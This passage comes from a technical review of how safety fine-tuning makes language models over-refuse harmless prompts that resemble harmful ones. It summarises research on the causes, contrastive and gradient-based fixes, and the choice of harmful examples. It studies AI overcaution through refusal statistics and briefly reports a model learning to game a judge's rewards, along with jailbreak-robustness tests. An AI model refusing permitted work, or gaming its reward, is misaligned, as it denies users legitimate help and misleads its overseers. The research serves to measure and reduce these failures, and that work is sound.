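*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes G as providing the energy and direction of the change. In SFT, G is the gap between the model's prediction and the target, so it shrinks to zero as the model learns the example. The term A accounts for the constraint that the probabilities at x′ must add up to one. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how similar the two prompts' gradients are, and so how much their scores depend on the same weights. If K is zero, training on x does not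 change the model's predictions at x′.

A model with only three weights illustrates the effect on refusals. It either refuses or answers each question, and its refusal score is the sum of the weights for the features the question has. The three features are asking how to hurt somebody, containing the word "kill", and opening with "how". All weights start at zero, so the model initially refuses every question half the time. The table gives its refusal rates after one training step with a learning rate of 1.

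| Question | Features | Trained to refuse the person question | Also trained to answer the Python question |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill a person | 3 | 82% | 62% |
| How to kill a Python process | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| How hurricanes form | 1 | 62% | 50% |

Here K counts the features that two questions share. Training the model to refuse the person question therefore raises the Python question's refusal score by two-thirds as much as the person question's, and the hurricane question's by one-third as much. When the same step includes both examples in a boundary pair, the changes to the weights on "kill" and "how" cancel, so only the weight on hurting people changes, as intended.

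Training on the Python example also lowers refusal of the person question from 82% to 62%, because influence runs both ways. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) gives the general rule that training on one example affects the model's response to another as much as training on the other affects its response to the first. In practice, the two effects also depend on how wrong the model currently is on each prompt. Further training steps would restore the lost refusals, since the weight on hurting people keeps growing.

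A model learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones faster when it clearly represents the feature that separates them. Suppose it registers "asking how to hurt somebody" at a strength of 0.2 instead of 1. Training on a pair of questions, one about hurting a person and one harmless, then raises the harmful question's refusal score by only 0.02 per step at first, instead of 0.5. The model learns the distinction 25 times more slowly, even though the labels are just as correct.

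Ordinary training may do little to change this. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022), which used an earlier form of the equation, notes that K stays almost constant in very wide networks trained with tiny learning rates. Real fine-tuning doesn't meet those conditions exactly, but according to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland confirmed a weaker version of this result for language models, in which the relative influence of one prompt on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. If so, pretraining largely determines how far refusals will spread.

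### Refusals of both kinds rise together

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured this spread in three open models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained each on 20,000 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. The two larger models learned to respond safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest to more than 75%. During the same training, the refusal rate for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose above 20%.

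They also followed three prompts through the training of the smallest model: one about hurricanes, one about eliminating jobs at a company, and one about "terminating" people the user dislikes. At each point they added up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases. The totals for the last two prompts rose and fell together. Even the total for the hurricane prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training, although the model kept answering it, so a refusal can become much more likely without changing the refusal rate.

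To find out why, Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary ones. The similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high throughout training. They conclude that ordinary SFT teaches the model to refuse without teaching it to tell harmful prompts from look-alikes.

The estimate covers only the highest-scoring candidates for the first token of the response, on the grounds that this token largely decides whether the model refuses. It also uses only part of the model's weights. More importantly, Lu and colleagues reduce K, which is a large table for a language model, to a single positive number that measures its overall size. This number reflects how strongly training on one prompt affects another, but not in which direction. The evidence that the effect favours refusal comes from the refusal probabilities, which they tracked separately.

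### The harmless parts of harmful requests

In the three-weight model, refusal spreads through the features that harmful and harmless questions share. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for such features in real training data. Most harmful requests consist largely of harmless parts. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video mentions making a video, endorsing a product and needing help, and SFT pairs the whole request with a refusal. Xue and colleagues call these harmless parts refusal triggers.

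The researchers used GPT-4o to extract the triggers in two steps. It listed the harmless events in a harmful request, then rewrote the request to keep those events and remove the harm, changing as little as possible. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents from a filing cabinet legally and securely. The researchers then submitted each rewrite to GPT-4o and repeated the extraction if GPT-4o did not answer helpfully. In this report's terms, each rewrite is a harmless look-alike matched to one harmful example.

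GPT-4o then paraphrased each rewrite at three levels. Level 1 kept every person, thing and action and changed only the wording. Level 2 could drop one of them, and level 3 could drop any number. At level 3, for example, the filing cabinet request became one about safely obtaining documents from an office. Xue and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 8B that other developers had altered to remove its refusals, and tested it on these requests before and after SFT.

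| Harmless request | Refused before training | After training on harmful examples only | After training with harmless data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted rewrite | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 paraphrase | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3 paraphrase | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The last column, where harmless data supplied 80% of the weight in the loss, is the most informative. Refusals there fell from 71% to 45% as the requests moved away from the harmful originals. The model trained only on harmful examples refused nearly every request in the table, so we can learn little about triggers from its fall from 100% to 96%. In the last column, new wording alone made almost no difference (71.4% against 70.6%), so the model was responding to the events and things that the request mentioned, not just to memorised phrases.

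Llama 2 showed the same pattern after a variant of SFT in which the target response opens with a few compliant words before refusing. With harmless data mixed in, the model refused 67% of the extracted rewrites and 32% of the level 3 paraphrases. Part of this gap existed before the training, when the model refused 22% of the rewrites and 3% of the paraphrases. Xue and colleagues also found that, in the model's internal representations, ordinary requests it refused lay closer to the triggers than those it answered, although this is only a correlation.

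If triggers cause the refusals, training the model to answer harmless requests built from them should help more than training it on unrelated harmless requests. Xue and colleagues compared 248 examples built from the triggers with about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca. The results below are for the altered Llama 3 8B. Koala contains ordinary user requests, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and SorryBench contains plainly worded harmful requests.

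| Harmless training data | Koala refused | GSM8K refused | OR-Bench hard subset refused | SorryBench not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 Alpaca examples | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 trigger-matched examples | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The matched examples did far better with about a ninetieth of the data, but the model still refused 59% of OR-Bench's hard look-alikes and four times as many Koala requests as before training. This training also made the model somewhat less likely to refuse harmful requests. On the two other sets of harmful requests, the share it failed to refuse rose from zero to 2% or 3%.

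The comparison probably makes the matched data look better than it is. The model trained with Alpaca refused nearly all school mathematics, and generic data need not cause a failure that severe. Lu and colleagues mixed a similar amount of Alpaca with 1,000 refusals, and their Llama 3 8B still answered between 59% and 94% of the look-alikes in five test sets.

Another experiment gives better evidence for matching. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless training examples from level 2 paraphrases instead, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55%, nearly as high as with Alpaca. Failures to refuse on SorryBench fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. The three-weight model would predict both changes. If the harmless example lacks a feature it should share with the harmful one, nothing cancels the refusal attached to that feature. Because the two examples have less in common, answering the harmless one also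 does less to undo the refusal of the harmful one.

Matching had a larger downside in reinforcement learning. It cut refusals of one set of harmless requests from 67% to 18%, but raised the share of harmful SorryBench requests that the model did not refuse from 8% to 25%. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a useless or confused reply to a harmful request would also count as a failure to refuse.

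### A few shared directions

Harmful examples could also dominate training because they push the weights in similar directions, so their effects add up over a training run, while the more varied effects of other examples partly cancel. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) computed the gradient of the loss for individual prompts in Llama 2 7B Chat. Gradients for harmful prompts with refusals were very similar to one another, while those for ordinary prompts and look-alikes pointed in many different directions.

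The gradients might agree whatever the prompt, just because refusals all sound alike. Chen and colleagues checked this by pairing ordinary prompts with the same 200 refusals. For each group, they found the ten directions that best captured the gradients and calculated what share of the gradients' total squared length lay in them.

| Prompts and responses | Share in the top ten directions | Share after removing the group's average gradient |
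|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, refusals | 78% | 59% |
| Ordinary prompts, the same refusals | 57% | 32% |
| Ordinary prompts, helpful answers | 29% | 24% |

Refusal wording therefore explains much of the concentration, since it raises the figure for ordinary prompts from 29% to 57%. The content of the harmful prompts adds another 21 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues then asked which way these shared directions push a look-alike, which the size of K cannot show. For each look-alike they computed two gradients, g_refuse for training the model to refuse it and g_answer for training the model to answer it properly. The gradients of harmful examples were more similar to g_refuse. The consequence follows from a margin, m, which is the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the helpful answer. After a step on harmful examples with average gradient g_harm, the margin changes by about

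Δm ≈ η · ⟨g_refuse − g_answer, g_harm⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. If g_harm agrees more with g_refuse than with g_answer, the step makes refusal of the look-alike relatively more likely. This happens even if every label in the training set is correct.

Chen and colleagues proved that a small enough step must raise the margin if the part of this product inside the shared directions is positive and larger than the size of the part outside them. In tests on three chat models (Gemma 7B and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2), this condition held for 70% to 84% of look-alikes at each of five points in training. The predicted changes correlated only weakly with the real ones (rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.37). Shared directions are therefore one cause of over-refusal but, as Chen and colleagues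 acknowledge, probably not the only one.

They also found that a simple classifier using the representations from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat could rank a harmful prompt above a harmless look-alike 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. By layer 29, close to the output, this had fallen to 68%. The model partly separates the two kinds of request in its middle layers and then loses much of that separation, which resembles the weakly represented feature in the three-weight example.

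### Pulling the two kinds of request apart

If harmful prompts and look-alikes are too similar inside the model, a contrastive loss is a natural remedy, because it acts on similarity directly. Lu and colleagues add a short contrastive stage before safety training. They take 250 look-alikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts, treat prompts of the same kind as positives and prompts of opposite kinds as negatives, and apply a loss called Circle loss to the representations at a middle layer. For each prompt the loss is

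L = log [ 1 + Σₙ exp(γ·aₙ·(sₙ − m)) · Σₚ exp(γ·aₚ·(1 − m − sₚ)) ]

where sₙ and sₚ are cosine similarities to negatives and positives, m = 0.25 and γ = 16. (This m is a fixed margin, unrelated to Chen and colleagues' m.) The weights are aₙ = sₙ − m and aₚ = 1 − m − sₚ, or zero where these would be negative. A harmful prompt and a look-alike with a similarity of 0.9 thus get a weight of 0.65, and a pair at 0.5 gets 0.25. Below 0.25 the push stops altogether, whereas InfoNCE would go on pushing slightly. Ordinary safety training follows, with the same data as before.

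The table compares this method with plain safety training and with a version that adds the XSTest look-alikes to the SFT data. Compliance is the average over four sets of look-alikes, leaving out XSTest because its prompts were in the training data.

| Model | Training | Look-alikes answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain | 72.0% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Look-alikes in SFT | 77.5% | 95% |
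| Qwen2.5-7B | Contrastive stage first | 88.0% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 81.8% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B | Look-alikes in SFT | 81.8% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B | Contrastive stage first | 91.5% | 91% |

The contrastive stage took less than a minute, but on these two models it needed about 80 GB of graphics memory, compared with about 50 GB for the safety training. It also damaged other abilities. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 56% to 51% on a set of hard science questions and from 45% to 39% on another science test. A judge preferred its answers to those of the plainly trained model 46% of the time. Running the stage for five passes through the data instead of three made the smallest model's answers noticeably worse.

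Lu and colleagues' proof that separating representations must reduce K contains an error. They show that two quantities are each no larger than a third, then wrongly conclude that the first is no larger than the second. The evidence for the claim is therefore their measurements, in which K between harmful prompts and look-alikes fell substantially. But they measured K on 25 look-alikes from XSTest, all of which had been used in the contrastive training stage, so the results don't establish that K also falls for new prompts. The improved compliance on the other test sets is indirect evidence that it does.

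Chen and colleagues tested the method again and found much less benefit. They compared it with plain SFT on four models and five sets of look-alikes, and in 12 of the 20 comparisons the models trained with the method answered fewer look-alikes. Their plain SFT was a stronger baseline because look-alikes with proper answers made up a fifth of its 500 examples, compared with about 1% of the SFT data in Lu and colleagues' version. Chen and colleagues also started from chat models that had already had safety training. The contrastive stage may help mainly when the training data contain few look-alikes.

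Their own method changes the gradients instead. Before training, they find the ten main directions of the harmful examples' gradients. During training, they subtract the part in those directions from each look-alike's gradient and leave the other gradients unchanged. A Circle-style loss on the last layer's representations separately pushes the two kinds of prompt apart.

It is not obvious why the subtraction should reduce over-refusal. In the three-weight model, it would stop training on the Python example from weakening refusal of the person question, but the model would learn to answer the Python question only a third as fast. That model has only two responses, so making one more likely makes the other less likely. A language model has countless possible responses, and training it on a helpful answer can make a refusal more likely too. Chen and colleagues found that, for about 70% to 76%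 of look-alikes, the subtracted part favoured the refusal over the answer.

On Llama 2 7B Chat, both parts of the method helped:

| Training | OR-Bench hard subset answered | CoCoNot look-alikes answered | Safe responses, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 26.5% | 72.0% | 96% |
| Plain SFT with look-alikes | 66.0% | 88.1% | 96% |
| SFT with subtraction only | 72.0% | 88.9% | 95% |
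| SFT with contrastive loss only | 69.0% | 88.4% | 96% |
| SFT with both | 77.0% | 90.2% | 96% |

Most of the improvement came from the data. Training on a hundred harmless look-alikes with proper answers, half of them from OR-Bench's hard subset, raised compliance on the rest of that subset from 26.5% to 66%, and the new method added 11 points. The direction of the subtraction mattered, since removing ten random directions gave worse results than plain SFT. Keeping the harmful examples at full weight also mattered, since halving it helped on some look-alikes but cut safe responses on JailbreakBench from 96% to 86%.

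The method added 23% to training time, and general test scores fell by less than a point on the three main models. Three human judges blindly compared 200 responses from each model and found that the method reduced refusals from 21.5% under plain SFT to 10% and gave more useful answers. The gains were much smaller on Qwen3-8B, a newer model that already answered 84% of the hard subset. There the method beat plain SFT by 0.2 to 2.3 points, depending on the test.

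Other researchers use contrastive losses mainly to resist attacks. *SafeInt* (2025) pulls the representations of jailbreaks towards those of openly unsafe requests. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, go further and try to make the model break down when it begins to produce harmful text. They use a triplet loss,

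L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

which is zero once the anchor a is closer to the positive p than to the negative n by at least the margin m, where d is a distance. For harmful text, the anchor is the new model's representation, the positive is the average of its harmful representations, and the negative is the original model's representation of the same text. The loss thus moves harmful text away from where the original model could continue it. For harmless text, the positive is the original representation and the negative is the harmful average, so the model should behave as before.

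A model that already refuses plain harmful requests provides few difficult examples. Simko and colleagues therefore train a small module that alters the model's internal representations until the model gives harmful answers, and they take 30% of the harmful representations from these attacks. These are also hard negatives, but they are made by changing the model's internal representations rather than the wording of a prompt.

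One test on Llama 3 8B used attacks that alter the model's internal inputs directly, which requires access to the weights. By one judge's count, 90% of attacks succeeded against the original model, 29% against an earlier defence called circuit breakers, 12% against the triplet loss alone and 5% against the triplet loss with hard negatives. The test covered only 41 harmful behaviours, so the drop from 12% to 5% amounts to three of them. A second judge, which often classifies a reply as harmful from its opening words alone, counted more successes with hard negatives (76%) than without them (66%). On the stronger of two text-based attacks, the second judge counted no successes against the triplet loss alone and 3.75% with hard negatives.

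Scores on general tests barely changed, and training took up to 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Mistral 7B remained much easier to attack than Llama 3 8B. Simko and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, and their 10,000 harmless examples came from ordinary conversations. The training data includes nothing specifically meant to keep the model answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A model that mistakes such a request for a harmful one may reply with gibberish instead of a refusal.

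## How difficult the harmful examples should be

In contrastive learning, hard negatives help until too many of them are mislabelled. Developers who pick harmful examples for safety training face a similar choice, with the added problem that models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones. Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested how difficult the harmful examples should be, and their results appear to conflict. In one, the hardest prompts gave the best protection against attacks; in another, the most difficult examples made training worse; and in the third, it helped to start with easy examples and work up.

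### Three measures of difficulty

The three experiments also measured difficulty differently. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) used the harmful rate, which doesn't require reference answers.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, scored each preference pair by its validation loss. They split a dataset in half at random, trained a model on one half with DPO, and computed the DPO loss on each pair in the other half. They repeated the split three times and averaged each pair's losses. A pair's validation loss is high if a model that has learned from similar pairs still favours the rejected response. They also recorded the training step after which a model reliably ranked each pair correctly. The two measures had a correlation above 0.92 on all four models they checked.

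The third measure is the preference alignment margin, from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026). The model answers the prompt once, and a small sentence encoder turns this answer ŷ, the safe response y⁺ and the unsafe response y⁻ into vectors e. The margin is

m = cos(e(ŷ), e(y⁺)) − cos(e(ŷ), e(y⁻))

If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe response and 0.5 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.3 and the pair counts as fairly easy. A pair with a negative margin is difficult.

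These measures can disagree. A prompt may have a harmful rate of 90% and still form an easy pair, if a little training on other pairs makes the model prefer the refusal. The margin also depends on a single sampled answer, so a prompt with a harmful rate of 50% may be classed as easy or difficult by chance.

Measured harmful rates are noisy too. With 64 samples, a prompt whose true rate is 10% will usually score between 3% and 17%, and a prompt whose true rate is 1% has a 53% chance of showing no harmful responses. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of noise by repeatedly labelling 1,023 mathematics problems, counting a problem as hard if a small model solved it at most 10% of the time. They measured agreement between two labellings as the number of problems labelled hard both times divided by the number labelled hard at least once. With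 8 to 16 samples per problem, agreement was only 0.63 to 0.73, and they project that reaching 0.90 would require about 242 samples per problem. Most of the disagreement concerned problems near the threshold.

### When a prompt has nothing to teach

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt. Suppose a judge gives each safe response a reward of 1 and each harmful one a reward of 0. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes responses more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the model always refuses or always complies, the rewards are all equal and every advantage is zero.

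To see what happens in between, let h be the harmful rate. In a large group, the average reward is 1 − h. Safe responses make up a share 1 − h of the group and have an advantage of h. Harmful responses make up a share h and have an advantage of −(1 − h). The average squared advantage, a measure of the strength of the signal, is therefore

(1 − h) · h² + h · (1 − h)² = h(1 − h)

The variance of the reward is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It is highest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. *Prompt replay* (2026) derives an upper limit, proportional to this variance, on what a small training step can gain from a prompt.

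Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which gives every mixed group the same average squared advantage. The chance that a group is mixed, 1 − hᴳ − (1 − h)ᴳ, is then what matters. The table lists both quantities alongside the push in SFT on a refusal, which equals h for a model that can only refuse or answer.

| Harmful rate | Push in SFT | Reward variance | Chance that a group of 8 is mixed |
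|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

A prompt on which the model always fails produces the largest update in SFT and none in GRPO. Some developers therefore choose the training method by difficulty. *DT-Guard* (2026) has a safety classifier label each item three times. It drops the items that the classifier always gets right, uses those it always gets wrong for SFT with a written explanation, and turns the rest into preference pairs. *CHASE* (2026) trains a chat model with GRPO, has another model write refusals for the jailbreaks that the chat model still never refuses, and then trains the chat model on those refusals with SFT.

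For a model that has already had safety training, the more common problem is at the other end of the table, where every response in a group is safe. A rough calculation from the harmful rates that Gupta and colleagues found for Llama 3 8B suggests that only about a quarter of groups of eight would contain both safe and harmful responses. One remedy is a finer reward. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) set the reward for a response to a harmful prompt at one minus the judge's probability that the response was harmful, so two safe responses could still get different rewards. With an added reward for helpfulness on other prompts, this cut attack success on Llama 3.1 8B from 28.7% to at most 3.3%. When the researchers rounded the same judge's probabilities to 0 or 1, the model learned in both runs to produce more of the harmful responses that the judge confidently rated as safe.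 However, if all eight responses are safe, the differences between their finer rewards may reflect only the judge's quirks, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies them.

The other remedy is to train only on prompts of medium difficulty. Bae, Hong and colleagues did this for mathematics in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025), keeping only problems that the model currently solved in 30% to 70% of attempts. The average score on five tests rose from 26.3% without the filter to 30.1% with it for a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 39.6% to 41.8% for one with 7 billion. Filtering only once, before training, raised the smaller model's average by at most 2.1 points, because a problem's difficulty changes as the model learns.

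The evidence for using examples of medium difficulty is weaker in safety. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) selected items that a safety classifier got right in two or three of four attempts. Extra SFT on these items gave marginal gains, while GRPO on them lowered the overall score. People may also disagree about items on which a safety classifier's answers vary, whereas a program can check the answers to mathematics problems.

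### Mining a model's own failures

Gupta and colleagues tested difficulty in SFT. They started with Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, chat models that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They took 5,000 harmful jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, sampled 64 responses to each, and classified every response by a vote of three safety classifiers. On the 8B model, 2,607 prompts never produced a harmful response and five always did. They dropped both sets, because the first gave the model nothing to correct and the second gave it no safe response to imitate. That left 2,388 prompts for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model. The training target for each prompt was one of the model's own safe responses, picked at random.

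They then built five training sets:

- Hard: the half of these prompts with the highest harmful rates, hardest first.
- Random: a random half of the same prompts, in random order.
- Control: the same number of ordinary harmless prompts.
- Hard-Mixed: the Hard set, alternating one for one with harmless requests in jailbreak style.
- Random-Mixed: the Random set, alternating with the same harmless requests.

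Many prompts in the hardest half were not especially hard. The lowest harmful rate in that half was 9.4% on the 8B model, and nearly two-thirds of its prompts had rates below 40%. Judging by the published distribution, the average was about 38%, compared with 21% for the random half.

The table gives the results for the 8B model. The first two columns of figures come from WildJailbreak's test prompts and the third from WildGuardMix, another public collection.

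| Training set | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak-style requests refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on harmful examples alone made the model refuse about four-fifths of harmless requests in jailbreak style. On a second set of such requests, refusals rose from 20.2% to between 74% and 80%. The Control set raised refusals by only 8 to 10 points, so most of the increase came from the harmful examples rather than from further training. Their difficulty made little difference at this stage, since the easier and harder halves both taught the model to refuse most requests that looked like jailbreaks.

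The choice of prompts mattered once training included harmless requests to limit refusals. Models trained on Hard-Mixed let through about a third fewer jailbreaks than those trained on Random-Mixed, but refused many more harmless requests. The 3B model showed the same pattern. After Hard-Mixed, 3.4% of jailbreaks succeeded and the model refused 66.2% of harmless requests, compared with 6.8% and 52.4% after Random-Mixed. On WildGuardMix, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded against the 8B model rose slightly from 3.2% before training to 4.4% after Random-Mixed, and barely fell, to 2.9%, after Hard-Mixed.

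### Better judgement or more refusal?

A model can stop more jailbreaks by getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or by becoming readier to refuse both. A standard index from the psychology of perception, d′, separates the two:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests handled safely) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If a model only becomes more likely to refuse overall, both terms rise by the same amount and d′ stays the same. Using the first two columns of the table, d′ is 2.0 for the original 8B model, 1.0 after Hard, 1.1 after Random, 1.7 after Hard-Mixed and 1.9 after Random-Mixed. For the 3B model, it falls from 1.9 to 1.4 after either mixed set.

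By this estimate, difficult prompts did not improve discrimination on either model, and may have slightly reduced it on the larger one. They moved the model along the trade-off towards safety, which is also how Gupta and colleagues interpret their results. The index is only a rough guide, because it assumes equally wide bell curves for the two kinds of request and each figure comes from a single training run.

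The harder set may have given a stronger training signal. Judging by the average harmful rates, the signal from the hardest half would start nearly twice as strong as the signal from the random half. Another possibility is that jailbreaks often succeed because the model represents them much like harmless requests, in which case learning to refuse them would generalize more widely. The sets also differed in order, which may have contributed. The Hard set presented its most difficult prompts early, when the learning rate was near its peak, while the Random set was shuffled.

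A more informative experiment would train on each half with several proportions of harmless requests, then compare attack success at equal rates of over-refusal. Gupta and colleagues tried only two proportions, no harmless requests and one for each harmful request. A developer might get the same result by mixing random harmful prompts with fewer harmless ones, without sampling 320,000 responses to find the hard prompts.

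### Pairs that are too difficult

Gao and colleagues found that difficult examples lowered performance, but they were training models for general helpfulness. They applied DPO to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two public sets of preference pairs. They compared training on all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easy to difficult, and only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. In the easy-to-difficult runs, performance fell once training reached the difficult pairs. Training on the easy pairs alone worked about as well in random order as in sorted order, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

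AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge to compare a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral 7B won 12.5% of these comparisons after training on all the pairs and 28.9% after training on only the easiest half. Llama 3 8B won 15.5% and 25.3%, respectively.

The useful limit rose with model size. In a separate test on three Qwen2.5 models, performance peaked with the easiest 64% of pairs for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B and 81% for the 14B. Gao and colleagues conclude that the remaining pairs exceeded each model's capacity. Pairs near the limit often involved long arithmetic or translation between languages such as Japanese and Filipino.

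Wrong labels might explain the decline instead. Gao and colleagues tested this by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the most difficult 40% of pairs, but the decline still occurred. This rules out only that most of those labels were reversed. If a quarter were reversed, swapping every pair would correct those but make the other three-quarters wrong. When the researchers read the three most difficult pairs in one dataset, they judged two to be mislabelled.

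Which examples are too difficult also depends on what the developer wants the model to do. Mistral 7B scored 30.4% on school mathematics after ordinary DPO but 14.5% after training on the easiest half of the pairs, partly because it stopped giving answers in the required format. With the easiest 60%, the score was 28.6%.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) gives nearly the opposite advice. It recommends pairs for which the model only weakly favours the preferred response, because these produce larger gradients. However, a large gradient helps only if the label is right and the model can learn what the pair teaches. Examples that seem unlearnable may just be slow to learn. Chakma and colleagues re-examined mathematics problems that earlier researchers had called unlearnable and found that a model improved on them about a third as fast as on problems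 called learnable.

### From easy to hard

Kumar and colleagues kept the difficult pairs but changed when those pairs appeared in training. They used 10,931 pairs of safe and unsafe responses, left after a label audit removed 88% of the candidates. Their three models were versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which other developers had removed the safety training.

The method sorts the pairs by preference alignment margin, divides them into an easy, a middle and a difficult third, and trains on each in turn. Within each stage, the model starts with the easiest pairs and draws on a growing pool. After t of the stage's T steps, the share of pairs in the pool is

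c(t) = √( (1 − c₀²) · t/T + c₀² ), with c₀ = 0.01

so half the pairs are available a quarter of the way through and 71% at the halfway point. Between stages, the current model replaces π₀ in the DPO loss. DPO's push on a pair weakens as the model moves away from π₀ in the intended direction, and the replacement restores it to half its maximum.

The table shows the share of harmful responses on three public tests, averaged over the three models. Topics that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts.

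| Method | Replaces π₀ between stages | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, random order | No | 23.5% |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | No | 19.3% |
| Growing pool | No | 13.9% |
| Three stages, random order within each | Yes | 19.1% |
| Three stages, growing pool in each | Yes | 9.9% |

The full method lowered the rate by 13.6 points. Average success across five kinds of jailbreak fell from 37.4% to 20.9%, and scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

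Easy-to-hard order alone accounts for only about 4 of the 13.6 points. The growing pool did much better, but it changes how often the model trains on each pair as well as when. If every batch samples the pool evenly, a pair's expected number of appearances is about 2(1 − d) times the average, where d is its rank from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest), so the easiest pairs appear about twice as often as under ordinary DPO and the hardest almost never. Part of the gain may therefore come from training less on difficult pairs, which would agree with Gao and colleagues. None of the five methods separates the effect of order from the effect of frequency, and none orders pairs from hard to easy.

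Replacing π₀ also lets the model move further from where it began. By the end, the full method separated safe from unsafe responses about 2.5 times as much as ordinary DPO did. Longer training or a smaller β might achieve some of that separation without sorting.

### Why the results differ

"Difficult" meant different things in the experiments. The model had given at least one safe response to every prompt in Gupta and colleagues' hardest half, and it learned to imitate such a response, so it could handle every prompt in the set. Gao and colleagues' most difficult pairs were those a model still ranked wrongly after training on similar data, and some required skills it lacked. Refusing takes little skill, so limited capacity probably matters less for learning to refuse than for learning when not to. The smaller of Gupta and colleagues' two models did refuse more harmless requests than the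 larger one after the same mixed training.

How much selection can help depends on the starting model. Llama 3 8B already resisted most jailbreaks, so it would have learned almost nothing from more than half of a random sample. Without their safety training, the models in Kumar and colleagues' experiment gave harmful responses to 73% to 94% of the test prompts, so they could learn from almost any harmful example, and the order of the examples could matter. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the original, safety-trained versions, those models had little room to improve. The largest change was from 6.7% to 3.8% on one test, in a single run.

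The effect of a wrong label depends on the training loss. In SFT, it trains the model towards a bad response, while in DPO, a swapped pair also trains the model away from the good one. Gupta and colleagues relied on three judges and Kumar and colleagues used audited pairs, but Gao and colleagues used public datasets largely unchanged. The difficult examples in the two safety experiments were therefore more likely to be correctly labelled than those in Gao and colleagues' data.

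The tests also differ, especially in how well they could detect over-refusal. Gao and colleagues did not measure it. Kumar and colleagues report near-zero over-refusal on XSTest, but ordinary DPO also scored near zero, at 0.0% to 1.6% depending on the model, so this result is no reason to prefer their method. XSTest's plain questions also failed to detect most of the over-refusal in the model that Jiang and colleagues trained on WildJailbreak's harmful half. Kumar and colleagues' models could therefore have a side effect like the one Gupta and colleagues found without it showing up on XSTest.

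## What mislabelled examples do

Wrong labels may be one reason the most difficult preference pairs made training worse. How much damage they do depends on where they come from. Some are random flips, unrelated to an example's content, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. Others are systematic errors, which a judge repeats on the same kind of text. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, compared their GPT-4o-mini judge with human labels on 200 responses, half of which the judge had labelled safe. The judge was wrong about 14, and 13 of those were unsafe responses it had labelled safe.

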